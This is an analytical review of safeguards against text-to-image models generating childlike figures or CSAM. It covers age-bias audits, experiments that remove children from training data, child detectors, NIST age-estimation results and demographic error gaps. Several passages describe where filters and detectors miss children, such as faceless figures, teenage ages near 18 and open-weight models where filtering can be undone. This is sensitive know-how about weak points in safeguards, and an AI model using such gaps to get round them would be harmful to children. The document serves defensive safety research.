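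Raters can also share a prejudice. Castleman and Korolova cite earlier research in which people overestimated the ages of Black children, so some of the age gap in their own study may come from the raters rather than the image models, even though they balanced the panel by race and gender. A uniform prejudice cannot explain all of their results, because one model's Black figures looked 1.2 years younger than its white ones when the requested age was 10. The differences between models are therefore better evidence about the models than the size of the gap in any one of them.

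It is probably most practical to use software for most of the images and people for a sample. Weinmann and colleagues warn that software for analysing pictures of women and men can be biased, and they checked theirs by measuring 30 images by hand. One researcher also classified the sex of every person in the relevant pictures, and a second independently classified 20% of them; the two agreed completely. Age would need a larger sample, because people disagree about it more and the software's errors may differ by sex and ethnicity.

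### What the audits do not measure

Few audits report how often a person requested as an adult looks under 18, which is the most important figure here. Readers cannot work it out from average errors or from age groups such as 10–19 that include both minors and adults.

A single score for age can be even less informative. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *T2ISafety*, a safety benchmark, tested 15 models and sorted the people they drew into children, young adults, middle-aged and elderly. The benchmark's score for age is:

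score = 1 − H / ln 4, where H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of people in each group. The score is 0 if all four groups are equally common and 1 if everyone belongs to the same group. The 15 models scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and lower scores count as fairer. A model that drew 70% young adults and 10% of each other group would score 0.32, and so would one that drew 70% children and 10% of each other group. A model that drew children in a quarter of its pictures, and each other group equally often, would get a perfect score. Equal shares are a reasonable target for fairness, but the score does not measure leakage.

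The experiments also cover a narrower range of pictures than people ask for in practice. Novikov et al., Wei et al. and Weinmann et al. all used portraits, which show little of the body. An audit of faces will miss a figure that looks childlike because of its build or height. Wei et al. also replaced any image in which their software could not find a face, including 29% of one model's pictures of fearful people.

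Some groups appear too rarely in generated images to measure. When Wei and colleagues left sex and ethnicity unspecified, only 1.3% of the neutral portraits showed Black women under 40, and four of the eight models produced none. An audit needs to request such groups by name, as Castleman and Korolova did, to find out whether the model gets their ages wrong. These audits are also limited because none includes a model released after 2025.

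Tests on ordinary portraits also don't measure how old people look in sexual images. Dinkar and colleagues found explicit content in 22% of their images, although they had not tried to bypass the models' safeguards and one model had been trained on pictures considered safe for work. This figure is separate from the 74% for young-looking people, and a safety team would need to know how often both problems occur in the same picture.

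Finally, the samples are too small to detect rare failures. If a developer checks n pictures and finds no failures, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Wei and colleagues collected a thousand portraits for each model and wording. Even if none showed a failure, the true rate could be as high as about three in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pictures with no failures.

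## Experiments that remove children from the training data

The studies so far show that apparent age is correlated with other traits in generated images, but not that the training images are the cause. A direct test is to change the training images, retrain the model and see whether the people it generates look older or younger. Creţu and colleagues did this while evaluating a safety policy of keeping images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content.

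### Why removing known abuse images is not enough

After developers remove CSAM from the training data, a model can still combine concepts that never appeared together in its training images. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, showed this with a harmless pair of traits. They trained diffusion models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in eyeglasses, but no pictures of blonde people in eyeglasses. Given enough training pictures, the models could generate blonde people wearing eyeglasses.

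Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) asks developers of open-source models to make their best efforts to keep children out of any training dataset with adult sexual content. This separation is meant to make deliberate misuse harder and to make the model less likely to produce abuse images by accident in response to an innocuous request (leakage). Several large companies have pledged to follow the guidance, but Creţu and colleagues found no earlier test of whether removing children works.

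A developer can also separate children from sexual content in the training data by removing the sexual content, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, wrote that "you can't have children and NSFW [sexual] content in an open model", according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Researchers later found that the 2.x models could still produce explicit images. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children instead, because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Removing every picture of a person is more thorough, but an earlier model trained that way could not draw people at all, and few users would want such a model.

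### The datasets and the filter

The researchers used two public collections of web pictures with captions. CC3M covers many subjects and has carefully cleaned captions. LAION-Face contains only pictures in which software found a human face, and its captions are much messier. For each collection, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on a filtered version. The models had the same design as Stable Diffusion 1.x, with a ready-made text encoder and an image network trained from scratch.

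The filter removed a picture if either of two checks indicated a child. One check used a model that processed the picture and its caption together, and the other searched the caption for several hundred words and phrases that refer to young people.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of all pictures removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Share of child pictures removed | 93.9% | 87.3% |
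| Child pictures left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |

The researchers estimate that about three in four of the pictures removed from CC3M, and three in five of those removed from LAION-Face, showed no child. One reason is that the word search also matched parts of longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration". The word list also included "young woman" and "young man", so the filter removed some pictures of young adults.

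### A harmless stand-in

Testing the models on CSAM would be illegal, so Creţu and colleagues used "a child wearing glasses". Glasses replace sexual content as the second concept a model must combine with a child. Like nudity, they can change how recognisable someone is and whether a viewer takes the person for a child.

The researchers recruited 1,135 adults online to judge the pictures. Each person saw 12 pictures from a single model, so no one could compare models directly, and at least three people rated each picture. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how confident they were that the picture showed a child in glasses, and estimated the child's age.

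Filtering lowered the raters' confidence by 2.4 points for CC3M and 2.1 for LAION-Face. But with simple prompts, 12 attempts on the filtered CC3M model and nine on the filtered LAION-Face model were enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. The figure of 12 implies that the filtered CC3M model still succeeded in 22% to 24% of its pictures. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), an article from the lead researcher's institute, puts the extra effort at up to about ten attempts. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models, which only their owners can run and change, and that users can undo it in open-weight models.

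The children also looked older. Their average estimated age rose from 7.6 to 15.0 for CC3M and from 7.4 to 15.4 for LAION-Face. Adjusted for the style and quality of the pictures, the estimated difference was 6.5 to 7.9 years, depending on the dataset and the wording of the prompts.

The shift in apparent age from seven to fifteen has at least two possible explanations. The filter may have missed more teenagers than small children, leaving teenagers as the model's main examples of a child. Or the model may have had so few examples of children that it borrowed features from adults. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In both cases most of the figures would still be minors, so the shift does not solve the problem of leakage, where the relevant threshold is 18.

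### Older mothers

The researchers also asked each model for 50 pictures of a "woman" and 50 of a "mother", without mentioning age. Raters estimated the age of the oldest person in each picture. The researchers then repeated the test with models trained on data screened with a more precise filter, which removed far fewer pictures without children but missed slightly more pictures with children. The table shows how many years older (+) or younger (−) the person looked than in pictures from the model trained on unfiltered data. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

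| Request | Filter | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mother" | Original | +12.5* | +8.8* |
| "mother" | More precise | +13.6* | +2.9 |
| "woman" | Original | −6.3 | +2.8 |
| "woman" | More precise | −4.2 | −0.7 |

The paper's introduction states that filtering made images of young women less likely for both requests, but the age ratings support this only for "mother". For "woman", the differences go in both directions and are small enough to be due to chance. With only 50 pictures per model, the experiment could easily miss a real change of a few years.

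### Why this is causal evidence

The filtered and unfiltered models started from the same initial weights and were trained on their data in the same order. For each request, both models also generated pictures from the same random noise. As a result, the pictures often matched in pose, background and clothing, but the person looked older in the filtered model's version. The systematic difference between the models was their training data, so the filtering is the best explanation for the change in age.

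The result for "mother" is especially relevant to leakage because the request doesn't state an age, yet removing pictures of children changed the apparent age of adults. Creţu and colleagues explain that a filter removes some kinds of picture within a concept more often than others, which biases the remaining pictures. Mothers photographed with a child under 18 are usually younger than mothers photographed alone or with grown-up children, so the filter mostly removes pictures of younger mothers.

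A small invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a collection has 600 pictures of mothers with children, in which the mothers are 35 on average, and 400 pictures of mothers without children, in which they are 50. The average is 41. A filter that removes 94% of the pictures with children leaves 36 of them, and the average becomes:

(36 × 35 + 400 × 50) / 436 ≈ 48.8

After filtering, the mothers in the collection are almost eight years older on average, although the filter had no rule about the age of adults. A model trained on the remaining pictures will tend to draw older mothers.

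Both models used the same text encoder, so the shift must have arisen in the image network. The experiment left the encoder unchanged, so it does not rule out associations in the encoder as well.

Two weaknesses limit the causal claim. The researchers trained only one model with each filter on each dataset, so they could not measure how much the ages would vary between repeated runs. The original filter also removed many pictures of adults. On CC3M, the shift for "mother" persisted with the more precise filter, which suggests that removing the pictures of children caused it. On LAION-Face, most of the shift disappeared, so removing adults by mistake may have caused much of the original shift there. In either case, changing the training data changed an age that nobody had requested.

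The experiment did not measure how often people looked under 18 when the prompt asked for an adult, so Thorn's claim that separation reduces accidental output is still an inference. The results for "woman" do not support it.

### Costs to ordinary users

A model that draws children badly is poorly suited to picture books, school materials and family scenes. Filtering also affected requests that did not mention children. The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at drawing a playground, probably because every picture in that dataset contains a face and most faces in playgrounds belong to children. On CC3M, where more than half the pictures show no people, the original filter made no clear difference.

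Filtering also had less predictable side effects. On LAION-Face, it made pictures of women and mothers more likely to look like paintings or other artwork rather than photographs. The researchers also noticed more head coverings on mothers in images from models trained on filtered data, though they did not count them. The more precise filter removed some side effects on LAION-Face but created new ones on CC3M, including fewer recognisable playgrounds.

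Most of these effects would not have shown up in a standard quality score. The researchers compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, using four sets of test pictures for each dataset. The score changed significantly in only two of the eight comparisons, both on CC3M. Developers who filter their data need to check particular concepts, including the apparent age of adults, as well as overall quality.

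Removing a concept from a finished model can also have side effects. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing "red car" affected pictures of a red bus. Erasing "child" might similarly affect pictures of mothers or young adults, but the red car example involves objects, so it isn't evidence about age.

### Filtering as one layer

Creţu and colleagues tested filtering the training data on its own, but a company that runs its own model can combine it with other safeguards, so a safeguard that is weak alone can still be worth having. To use invented figures, suppose that a model draws an adult as a child in one picture in 10,000, and that an output filter catches 75% of these failures. One failure in 40,000 pictures would then get through. If separating the training data halved the model's failure rate, this would fall to one in 80,000.

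The calculation assumes that the output filter works equally well on the remaining failures, but it may not. The children drawn by models trained on filtered data looked about fifteen rather than seven, which is closer to the age at which people and software find it hardest to tell a minor from an adult. Removing children from the training data could therefore reduce the number of failures but make each one harder to catch. Nobody has measured the two safeguards together.

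More complete filtering might also work better. As a rough test, Creţu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. Neither the character's name nor 20 descriptions produced it, so written prompts may be unable to produce a concept that is entirely missing from the training data. Children are a harder case, because a model can learn much of what a child looks like from pictures of adults. Kale and colleagues list as an open problem whether removing, say, 99.9% of the unwanted pictures would be enough.

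### Larger datasets and newer models

The models in the experiment were small and used an old design. Creţu and colleagues trained each one for about five days on four graphics processors, and the models produced pictures only 256 pixels wide. Commercial models learn from billions of pictures. The researchers expect filtering to have a similar effect on newer designs because it changes the training data, but they did not test this.

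They also expect filtering to protect less at a larger scale, since the same filter would leave more pictures of children behind. They cite the lower number of attempts on LAION-Face, the larger collection, as support. However, the filter also worked less well there. They estimate that children appeared in about 2% of the pictures left in LAION-Face and 0.6% of those left in CC3M. The comparison can't show whether the number of remaining pictures of children or their share caused the difference.

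In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how the number and the share of unsafe pictures in the training data each affect a newer type of model. They trained it on collections of up to about 8 million pictures, most of them AI-generated, with different shares of unsafe content such as violence, weapons and sexual images. When the share was the same, a model trained on 1 million pictures was about as unsafe as one trained on 8 million. When the number of unsafe pictures stayed the same but their share rose from 1.2% to 9.6%, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. If pictures of children behave similarly, a filter need not become less effective just because the collection grows. That is uncertain, because producing unsafe content in general is different from combining two particular concepts.

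These results support filtering as a partial measure. Removing all images that one classifier flagged as unsafe reduced unsafe output to 16.6%, and removing those flagged by any of four classifiers reduced it to 13.6%. Replacing the text encoder with one trained for safety reduced it to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues found no loss on three standard measures of quality, although such measures can miss changes like the older mothers.

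The benefit appeared only with the nine-tenths of test prompts that were written to produce unsafe images. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the images were unsafe regardless of the training data. Leakage arises from ordinary prompts, and none of the study's nine categories of unsafe content concerned apparent age. A developer would need to repeat the retraining experiment on a current model, using ordinary requests for adults, to learn whether removing children from the data makes fewer of those adults look under 18.

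## How age estimators and child detectors work, and how they score on existing images

Auditing a model and filtering its output both depend on software that detects whether a person in a picture looks under 18. Developers often build a child detector by adding a simple rule to an age estimator.

### From faces to a flag

A face-based child detector searches the picture for faces, estimates an age for each one, and flags the picture if the youngest estimate is below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 18, it flags the picture when

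min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) < 18

where a₁ to aₙ are the estimated ages of the n faces it has found. If it finds no face, it has no ages to compare and reports that there is no child. It therefore misses a child who has turned away from the camera, and often one whose face is very small or drawn in an unusual style.

Some estimators output a single age, and others output an age group. FairFace uses nine groups, one of which covers ages 10 to 19. Creţu and colleagues counted that whole group as children when they turned FairFace into a child detector, so their version flags many 18- and 19-year-olds even when FairFace puts them in the correct group.

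Amazon Rekognition, the commercial service that Kireev and colleagues tested, returns an age range for each of up to 100 faces. The developer must choose which part of the range to compare with the cut-off. If the range is 16 to 22, a rule based on the lower end flags the picture, but a rule based on the midpoint, 19, lets it through. Using the lower end catches more children but also flags more adults.

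Group pictures cause more false positives, because one wrong estimate is enough to flag the whole picture. If the estimator has a 5% chance of estimating any one adult's age as under 18, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of pictures that show ten adults.

### Bodies, captions and multimodal models

One version of MiVOLO looks for bodies as well as faces and estimates an age for each, so in principle it covers people whose faces are hidden. When Creţu and colleagues tested MiVOLO on pictures from LAION-Face, adding bodies left its recall at 59.1% and lowered its false positive rate from 1.5% to 1.3%. Body information had little chance to help in this test, because LAION-Face contains only pictures in which software has already found a face.

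Captions can reveal a child whom the face software misses. A developer can search captions for words such as "toddler", or have a language model infer from the whole caption that a child is likely, since a "happy family on the beach", for example, probably includes one. Neither method works if the caption gives no hint. One picture of a child in Kireev and colleagues' collection had a caption about athletes racing at a stadium. The language model can also flag a picture without a child, as it did with one of a pregnant woman because the caption mentioned her "baby bump".

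A multimodal model takes both pictures and text as input, so a developer can ask it whether a picture contains a child. Creţu and colleagues used LLaVA, a small model that anyone can download. LLaVA can use clothes, surroundings and body proportions as well as faces, and it doesn't need to find a face first. The developer can also give it the picture's caption.

Captions are much less useful for catching leakage than for cleaning up training data. A newly generated picture has no caption, only the request that produced it, and in a case of leakage that request describes an adult, so checking the text would not reveal the problem. The results for image-only methods are therefore the best guide to how well an output filter would work.

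### The Children in the Wild benchmark

Kireev and colleagues built the Children in the Wild benchmark by labelling 10,000 web pictures, 1,675 of which show a child. They drew these at random from the CC3M pictures they had downloaded in which software had detected people, about 42% of the total downloaded. The benchmark is harder than a set of portraits because it includes drawings, statues and partly visible bodies.

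The researchers tested Amazon Rekognition on the pictures and DeepSeek-V3, a language model, on the captions.

| Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Faces, midpoint of age range under 18 | 61.0% | 2.5% |
| Faces, lower end of age range under 18 | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Caption or faces (lower end) | 75.3% | 8.2% |

The face-based method missed 35.9% of the pictures with a child, even with the stricter rule. It found no face in 15.5% of them, so no cut-off could have raised its recall above 84.5%. In the other 20.4%, it found at least one face but estimated every detected face to be 18 or over. In some of these it overestimated the child's age, and in others it may have found only an adult's face.

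A higher cut-off detected more children, raising recall from 64.1% to 74.9%, but it also made the false positive rate 5.5 times as high, at about 28%. Adding captions gave slightly better recall with far fewer false positives. At its highest possible recall, the face-based method flagged 72.1% of the pictures without a child.

Captions helped because the two methods made partly different mistakes. Of all the child pictures, the language model found 11.2% that the face-based method missed, and the face-based method found 29.4% that the language model missed. Both missed 24.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 19.4% (0.541 × 0.359). Some pictures are evidently hard for both methods, so a developer who assumes independence will overestimate how much combining them helps.

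The benchmark's labels record whether a picture shows a child, but not the child's age. This matters for leakage because a detector could score well by finding toddlers and still miss most sixteen-year-olds.

### A comparison of more than 20 methods

Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 methods on the same 10,000 pictures. They also labelled 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, 237 of which show a child. The table gives recall, with the false positive rate in brackets.

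| Method | Children in the Wild | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Caption contains "child" or "children" | 10.6% (0.3%) | 5.5% (0.5%) |
| Language model reads the caption | 58.8% (5.9%) | 67.5% (7.0%) |
| Amazon Rekognition, midpoint rule | 61.0% (2.5%) | 86.1% (7.1%) |
| LLaVA, picture only | 87.9% (10.9%) | 80.2% (3.0%) |
| LLaVA with caption, plus a long word list | 93.9% (35.0%) | 87.3% (18.1%) |

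The best methods found about 94% of the children, but they also flagged about a third of the pictures without children. The last row shows the original filter from the retraining experiment. A developer with training pictures to spare may accept its false positives, but an output filter with the same error rate would frustrate many users.

The highest recall on LAION-Face was 92.4%, with a false positive rate of 13.3%, achieved by combining Amazon Rekognition with a language model that explained its reasoning before it answered. Because this set includes only 237 pictures of children, its recall figures are uncertain by about three to six percentage points in either direction, so small differences between methods mean little.

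The choice of test pictures can change which method looks best. Amazon Rekognition did much better on LAION-Face than on Children in the Wild, probably because every picture in LAION-Face has a detectable face, but LLaVA did worse on LAION-Face. Creţu and colleagues give another example, a study that reported 99.0% recall for multimodal models but tested only pictures of children whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family", and did not count drawings of children.

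Without captions, LLaVA was far better than the face-based method on the more varied pictures of Children in the Wild. A version built on a different language model did better still, with 90.0% recall and 8.0% false positives. A larger version of that model was no more accurate, with 88.3% recall and 8.3% false positives. The comparison does not include the multimodal models of late 2026, which are much more capable than LLaVA and so may find more children.

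The wording of the question also affected the results. When Creţu and colleagues added a definition of a child as anyone under 18, LLaVA's recall fell from 87.9% to 84.2% and its false positive rate from 10.9% to 7.7%. With DeepSeek-V3, however, a more precise question raised recall from 45.9% to 58.6% and the false positive rate from 3.3% to 6.2%. Kireev and colleagues had asked whether the caption referred to a child, while Creţu and colleagues asked whether the picture was more likely than not to contain one, and defined "child". Developers need to test the exact question their filter will use.

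LLaVA's training data included 1,983 of the test pictures, so Creţu and colleagues repeated the test without them. Recall changed by no more than two to three percentage points, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

Speed matters more for an output filter than for a one-off cleaning of training data. The most effective method on Children in the Wild took 0.17 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics processor. The most effective one on LAION-Face took 7.5 seconds, almost all of it spent on the caption. An output filter could skip the caption, which would add little.

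### Buffer ages

Developers can misclassify fewer teenagers as adults by using a buffer age, which is a cut-off above 18. Shops use the same idea when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age.

Suppose an estimator's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 years. The chance that it passes a person of age A at a cut-off of T is

P(pass) = 1 − Φ((T − A) / 3)

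where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a 17-year-old and a cut-off of 18, the estimate has to be at least one year too high, which is a third of a standard deviation. That happens about 37% of the time. With a cut-off of 25, the estimate has to be at least eight years too high, and the chance falls to about 0.4%.

| Cut-off | 15-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds flagged | 30-year-olds flagged |
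|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16% | 37% | 9% | under 0.01% |
| 21 | 2.3% | 9% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 84% | 5% |

Raising the cut-off from 18 to 25 increases the share of 22-year-olds flagged from 9% to about 84%. In a shop, a 22-year-old can show a passport, but a generated person has no ID, so the filter has to block the picture or send it to a reviewer. A service could block fewer pictures by steering its model towards adults who look well over 30, since the filter would flag few of them.

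A buffer age helps catch a child only if the estimator has found that child's face.

### NIST's results near the age of 18

The best public evidence on estimators' errors near 18 comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. In 2014, the most accurate estimator NIST tested was wrong by 4.3 years on average and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. NIST now runs a permanent test that any developer can enter. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), the first report from that test, gives a best average error of 3.1 years on the same kind of visa photographs.

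NIST's test of age estimators uses about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, immigration offices and border crossings, with true ages taken from official records. NIST calls it a false positive when an estimator judges someone under the legal age to be old enough. For a child detector, the same error is a false negative, because the detector has missed a child.

An August 2025 update covers 33 estimators, and the table shows results for six of them on photographs from immigration offices. The average error is for people aged 18 to 24. The pass rates are for 17-year-olds and give equal weight to both sexes and six regions of birth, because errors differ between these groups.

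| Estimator | Average error (years) | 17-year-olds who pass at 25 | 17-year-olds who pass at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 2.6 | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Regula 000 | 2.2 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Yoti 003 | 3.3 | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| ROC 001 | 3.2 | 6.8% | 1.3% |
| Neurotechnology 001 | 3.2 | 16.9% | 2.7% |
| Hzailu 001 | 5.9 | 52.2% | 26.3% |

At a cut-off of 25, Idemia's estimator had the lowest pass rate of the 33 estimators and Hzailu's had the highest, with a median of 7.8%. Younger teenagers were less likely to pass. Regula's estimator passed 0.1% of 14-year-olds at that cut-off, compared with 2.4% of 17-year-olds. As in the worked example, young adults were also affected, and Regula's estimator flagged 88% of 20-year-olds.

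The bell curve in that example makes a buffer age look safer than it is. A standard deviation of 3 years corresponds to an average error of about 2.4 years. Two estimators in NIST's test had that average error, yet they passed 4.2% and 5.1% of 17-year-olds at a cut-off of 25, more than ten times the predicted 0.4%. Large overestimates are probably more common than a bell curve predicts, or the estimators may tend to overestimate the age of 17-year-olds. Developers should measure pass rates directly rather than calculate them from an average error.

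Average error is also a poor way to choose between estimators. ROC 001 and Neurotechnology 001 have the same average error, but Neurotechnology's passes two and a half times as many 17-year-olds. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that the average does not show how many estimates are far too high. In February 2026, a newer ROC estimator had one of the ten lowest average errors for people from almost every region but ranked only 25th for false positives at ages 17 to 22, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

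Photograph quality also affects accuracy. Border photographs come from webcams, often with poor lighting and the head at an angle. Most estimators did worse on them than on the office photographs, and Yoti 003's average error rose from 3.3 to 4.3 years. NIST (2026) notes that people took off their glasses for the office photographs. In the 2024 results, four of the six estimators made larger errors when people wore glasses.

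Hanaoka and colleagues found that, among the estimators they tested, software trained only to answer whether someone is over a certain age did no better than software that estimates the age itself.

Accuracy has continued to improve. In NIST's May 2026 update, Dermalog's newest estimator had the lowest false positive rate in the test with a cut-off of 25, at 1.7% ± 1 percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. There is still no single best estimator, because the rankings change with the ages that matter most, the people in the photographs, the resolution and the cut-off (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*).

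NIST compares each estimate with the person's true age, but leakage concerns only how old a person looks. Some 17-year-olds look 25, and NIST counts an estimate of 25 for them as an error even though it matches their appearance. An estimator may therefore be better at judging apparent age than its NIST score suggests.

Estimating age is easier on NIST's photographs than on most web pictures, because NIST's are all official photographs of people facing a camera. The set has no drawings or distant figures. One estimator from the Czech Technical University had an average error of 2.4 years on NIST's office photographs. When Creţu and colleagues used it as a child detector on LAION-Face, with a cut-off age of 18, it missed 24% of the pictures with a child.

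### Two-part and direct detectors

Most pictures of children are harmless, so a CSAM filter needs to detect more than the presence of a child. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to finding new CSAM. A two-part detector combines a sexual-content classifier with a child detector and flags a picture only if both give a positive result. A direct detector is a single classifier trained under legal authority on material that child-protection organisations have confirmed to be CSAM. Developers can build a two-part detector without illegal material, so it is the more practical choice for most companies.

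A two-part detector misses a picture if either part misses it. Suppose the sexual-content classifier catches 95% of the target pictures and the child detector catches 90%. If their errors are independent, the recall of the combination is

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

The combination misses 14.5% of the target pictures, more than either part would miss alone. This figure assumes that the two parts miss pictures independently, but with parts this accurate, the assumption makes little difference. The combination would miss 15% if the two parts never missed the same picture, and 10% if the child detector also missed everything that the sexual-content classifier misses.

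A greater risk is that the child detector's recall, which was measured on ordinary pictures, is lower on sexual ones. If it fell from 90% to 70%, the combined recall would be 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%. The published benchmarks can't rule this out because they don't test child detectors on sexual images of minors.

Requiring both parts to flag an image greatly reduces false positives on everyday pictures. If the sexual-content classifier wrongly flags 1% of family photographs, the two-part detector can't flag more than 1% of them, even if every one shows a child. The requirement helps much less with sexual pictures of adults, because the sexual-content classifier correctly flags those. If it flags 95% of them and the child detector is LLaVA, with a false positive rate of 10.9%, the two-part detector would wrongly flag about 10% (0.95 × 0.109). On a service that allows adult sexual content, where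 leakage does the most harm, the result therefore depends almost entirely on the child detector.

The two approaches tend to miss different material. François and colleagues explain that two-part detectors can miss CSAM that doesn't match their two signals, such as pictures in which the child's face is not visible or the nudity is not explicit. A direct detector can learn other signs of abuse from its training material. It is probably weaker on leakage, because a leaked picture may look like ordinary adult content except for the person's apparent age, and a classifier that has learned the typical features of confirmed CSAM might overlook it. This weakness is an inference, not a measured result.

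A company with access to both a direct detector and the two-part detector can flag a picture if either one responds. Suppose the direct detector catches 80% of the target pictures (an invented figure) and its errors are independent of those of the two-part detector, which misses 14.5%. Together they would miss 0.145 × 0.20, or about 3%. The real share would probably be higher, because some pictures are hard for any detector, as they were for the captions and faces in Children in the Wild. False positives would also increase, since either detector could cause one.

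Buyers have little information to help them choose between the approaches. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM. Most of those that platforms disclose using are Thorn's Safer or Google's Content Safety API. A safety engineer usually can't find out which approach a vendor uses, or how its error rates vary with the age, sex and skin tone of the people shown. François is the founding president of ROOST, which builds open-source safety tools, and so has an interest in a more open market. The lack of published figures is still a problem, because a company can't calculate how many failures its filter will miss without knowing its detector's recall.

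## How detection errors differ by sex, skin colour and age

Even a published recall figure can mislead a company, because a detector can work well on average and badly for one group of people. Suppose nine-tenths of the children in a test set belong to one group, and a detector finds 90% of them but only 60% of the others. Its overall recall is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 87%, although it misses four in ten children from the smaller group.

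### Two kinds of harm

A detector that misses more children from one group gives those children less protection. In an image generator, more childlike figures from that group get past the output filter. Many platforms run similar detectors on uploaded photographs, where a miss can leave the abuse of a real child unnoticed.

A filter can also mistake an adult who looks young for a child. It may block lawful pictures of a 25-year-old woman with a round face, or of a man with a condition that limits his growth. Because a flag can lead to human review, a ban or a report to the authorities, a mistaken flag can amount to a false accusation.

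Missing a child is the more serious error, so developers accept many wrongly blocked pictures. However, a biased age estimator can cause both errors, each in a different group. For example, if it overestimates the ages of people from one region and underestimates the ages of people from another, it will pass more teenagers from the first region and block more adults from the second.

### How an average error hides the difference

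In NIST's tests of age estimators, Hanaoka and colleagues found that sex, region of birth, age and image quality all strongly affect accuracy, and that these factors interact. An estimator's accuracy for women in general may therefore not hold for young women from a particular region. The test photographs also show different populations, since the visa photographs come from consular offices in Mexico while the immigration-office photographs show people from all over the world.

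For ages 18 to 24 alone, NIST ran one estimator, Cognitec 000, on 857,763 visa photographs and 111,937 office photographs. Its average error was 2.6 years on the visa photographs and 2.5 years on the office photographs. With samples this large, chance has little effect on the averages, but they can still hide differences between groups.

One of NIST's main summary figures is an average of 26 averages, one for each sex at each of 13 ages, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. If an estimator's average error rose by three years for 17-year-old girls and stayed the same for everyone else, this figure would rise by only 3/26, or about 0.12 years, which a buyer comparing two products would hardly notice.

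In NIST's May 2026 update, Entrust's Onfido estimator had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, according to Biometric Update. NIST counts a false negative when the software judges someone too young who is in fact old enough, so in an output filter these would be wrongly blocked adults. The two rates were the lowest and second-lowest in the test so far, but the rate for men was still more than twice the rate for women. The article does not give the age limit used, so the rates can be used to compare the sexes but not to predict how many adults a particular filter would block.

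Errors also differ by region, although some of these differences are shrinking. Innovatrics brought its average error for East African men and women below 3.5 years, the level above which NIST highlights a result in yellow. Cognitec also reduced its error for East African women. These improvements suggest that developers can reduce regional gaps, but the results do not show what the two companies changed.

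The best estimator also depends on the age band and the type of error. In a 2025 update, Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16, while Idemia had the lowest false positive rate (minors taken for adults), according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*.

A worked example shows why equal average errors can hide unequal protection. Suppose an estimator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years in two groups of people. In the first group, it overestimates age by 2 years on average, and in the second it underestimates age by 2 years. The average error ignores direction, so it is the same for both. The chance that a 17-year-old passes a cut-off of 25 is

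P(pass) = 1 − Φ((25 − 17 − b) / 3)

This is the earlier formula for buffer ages, with a term b for the bias, +2 or −2.

| | Ages overestimated | Ages underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 17-year-olds who pass | 2.3% | 0.04% |
| 30-year-olds flagged | 1.0% | 16% |

A 17-year-old in the first group is more than 50 times as likely to pass as a 17-year-old in the second. A 30-year-old in the second group is about 16 times as likely to be blocked as a 30-year-old in the first. If the two groups are the same size, their biases cancel in the overall mean, so the estimator appears unbiased.

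NIST's results by group measure errors against true age, which generated people don't have, so applying the results to them needs some care. If an estimator overestimates the ages of people from one region and viewers do too, its estimates would match those people's apparent ages despite being wrong about their true ages. But viewers can also be prejudiced, for example about the ages of Black children.

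### Sexual-content classifiers

The sexual-content classifier, the other half of a two-part detector, has its own biases. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers that developers had used to clean datasets or filter generated images. The classifiers are now old, but one of them, CLIP-distance, was the output filter supplied with a common version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it replaced flagged pictures with black ones.

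All three convert an image to a list of numbers and then classify it. NSFW-CNN uses an ordinary image network, and CLIP-classifier adds a small trained network to CLIP. CLIP-distance has no training of its own and compares the CLIP numbers with those for 17 undisclosed sexual concepts. The first two flag an image that scores above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the third uses a preset similarity threshold.

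The researchers ran the classifiers on harmless pictures from the same web collection as CC3M, so every flag was a false positive. People had already labelled the apparent sex, skin tone and age of those shown in the pictures.
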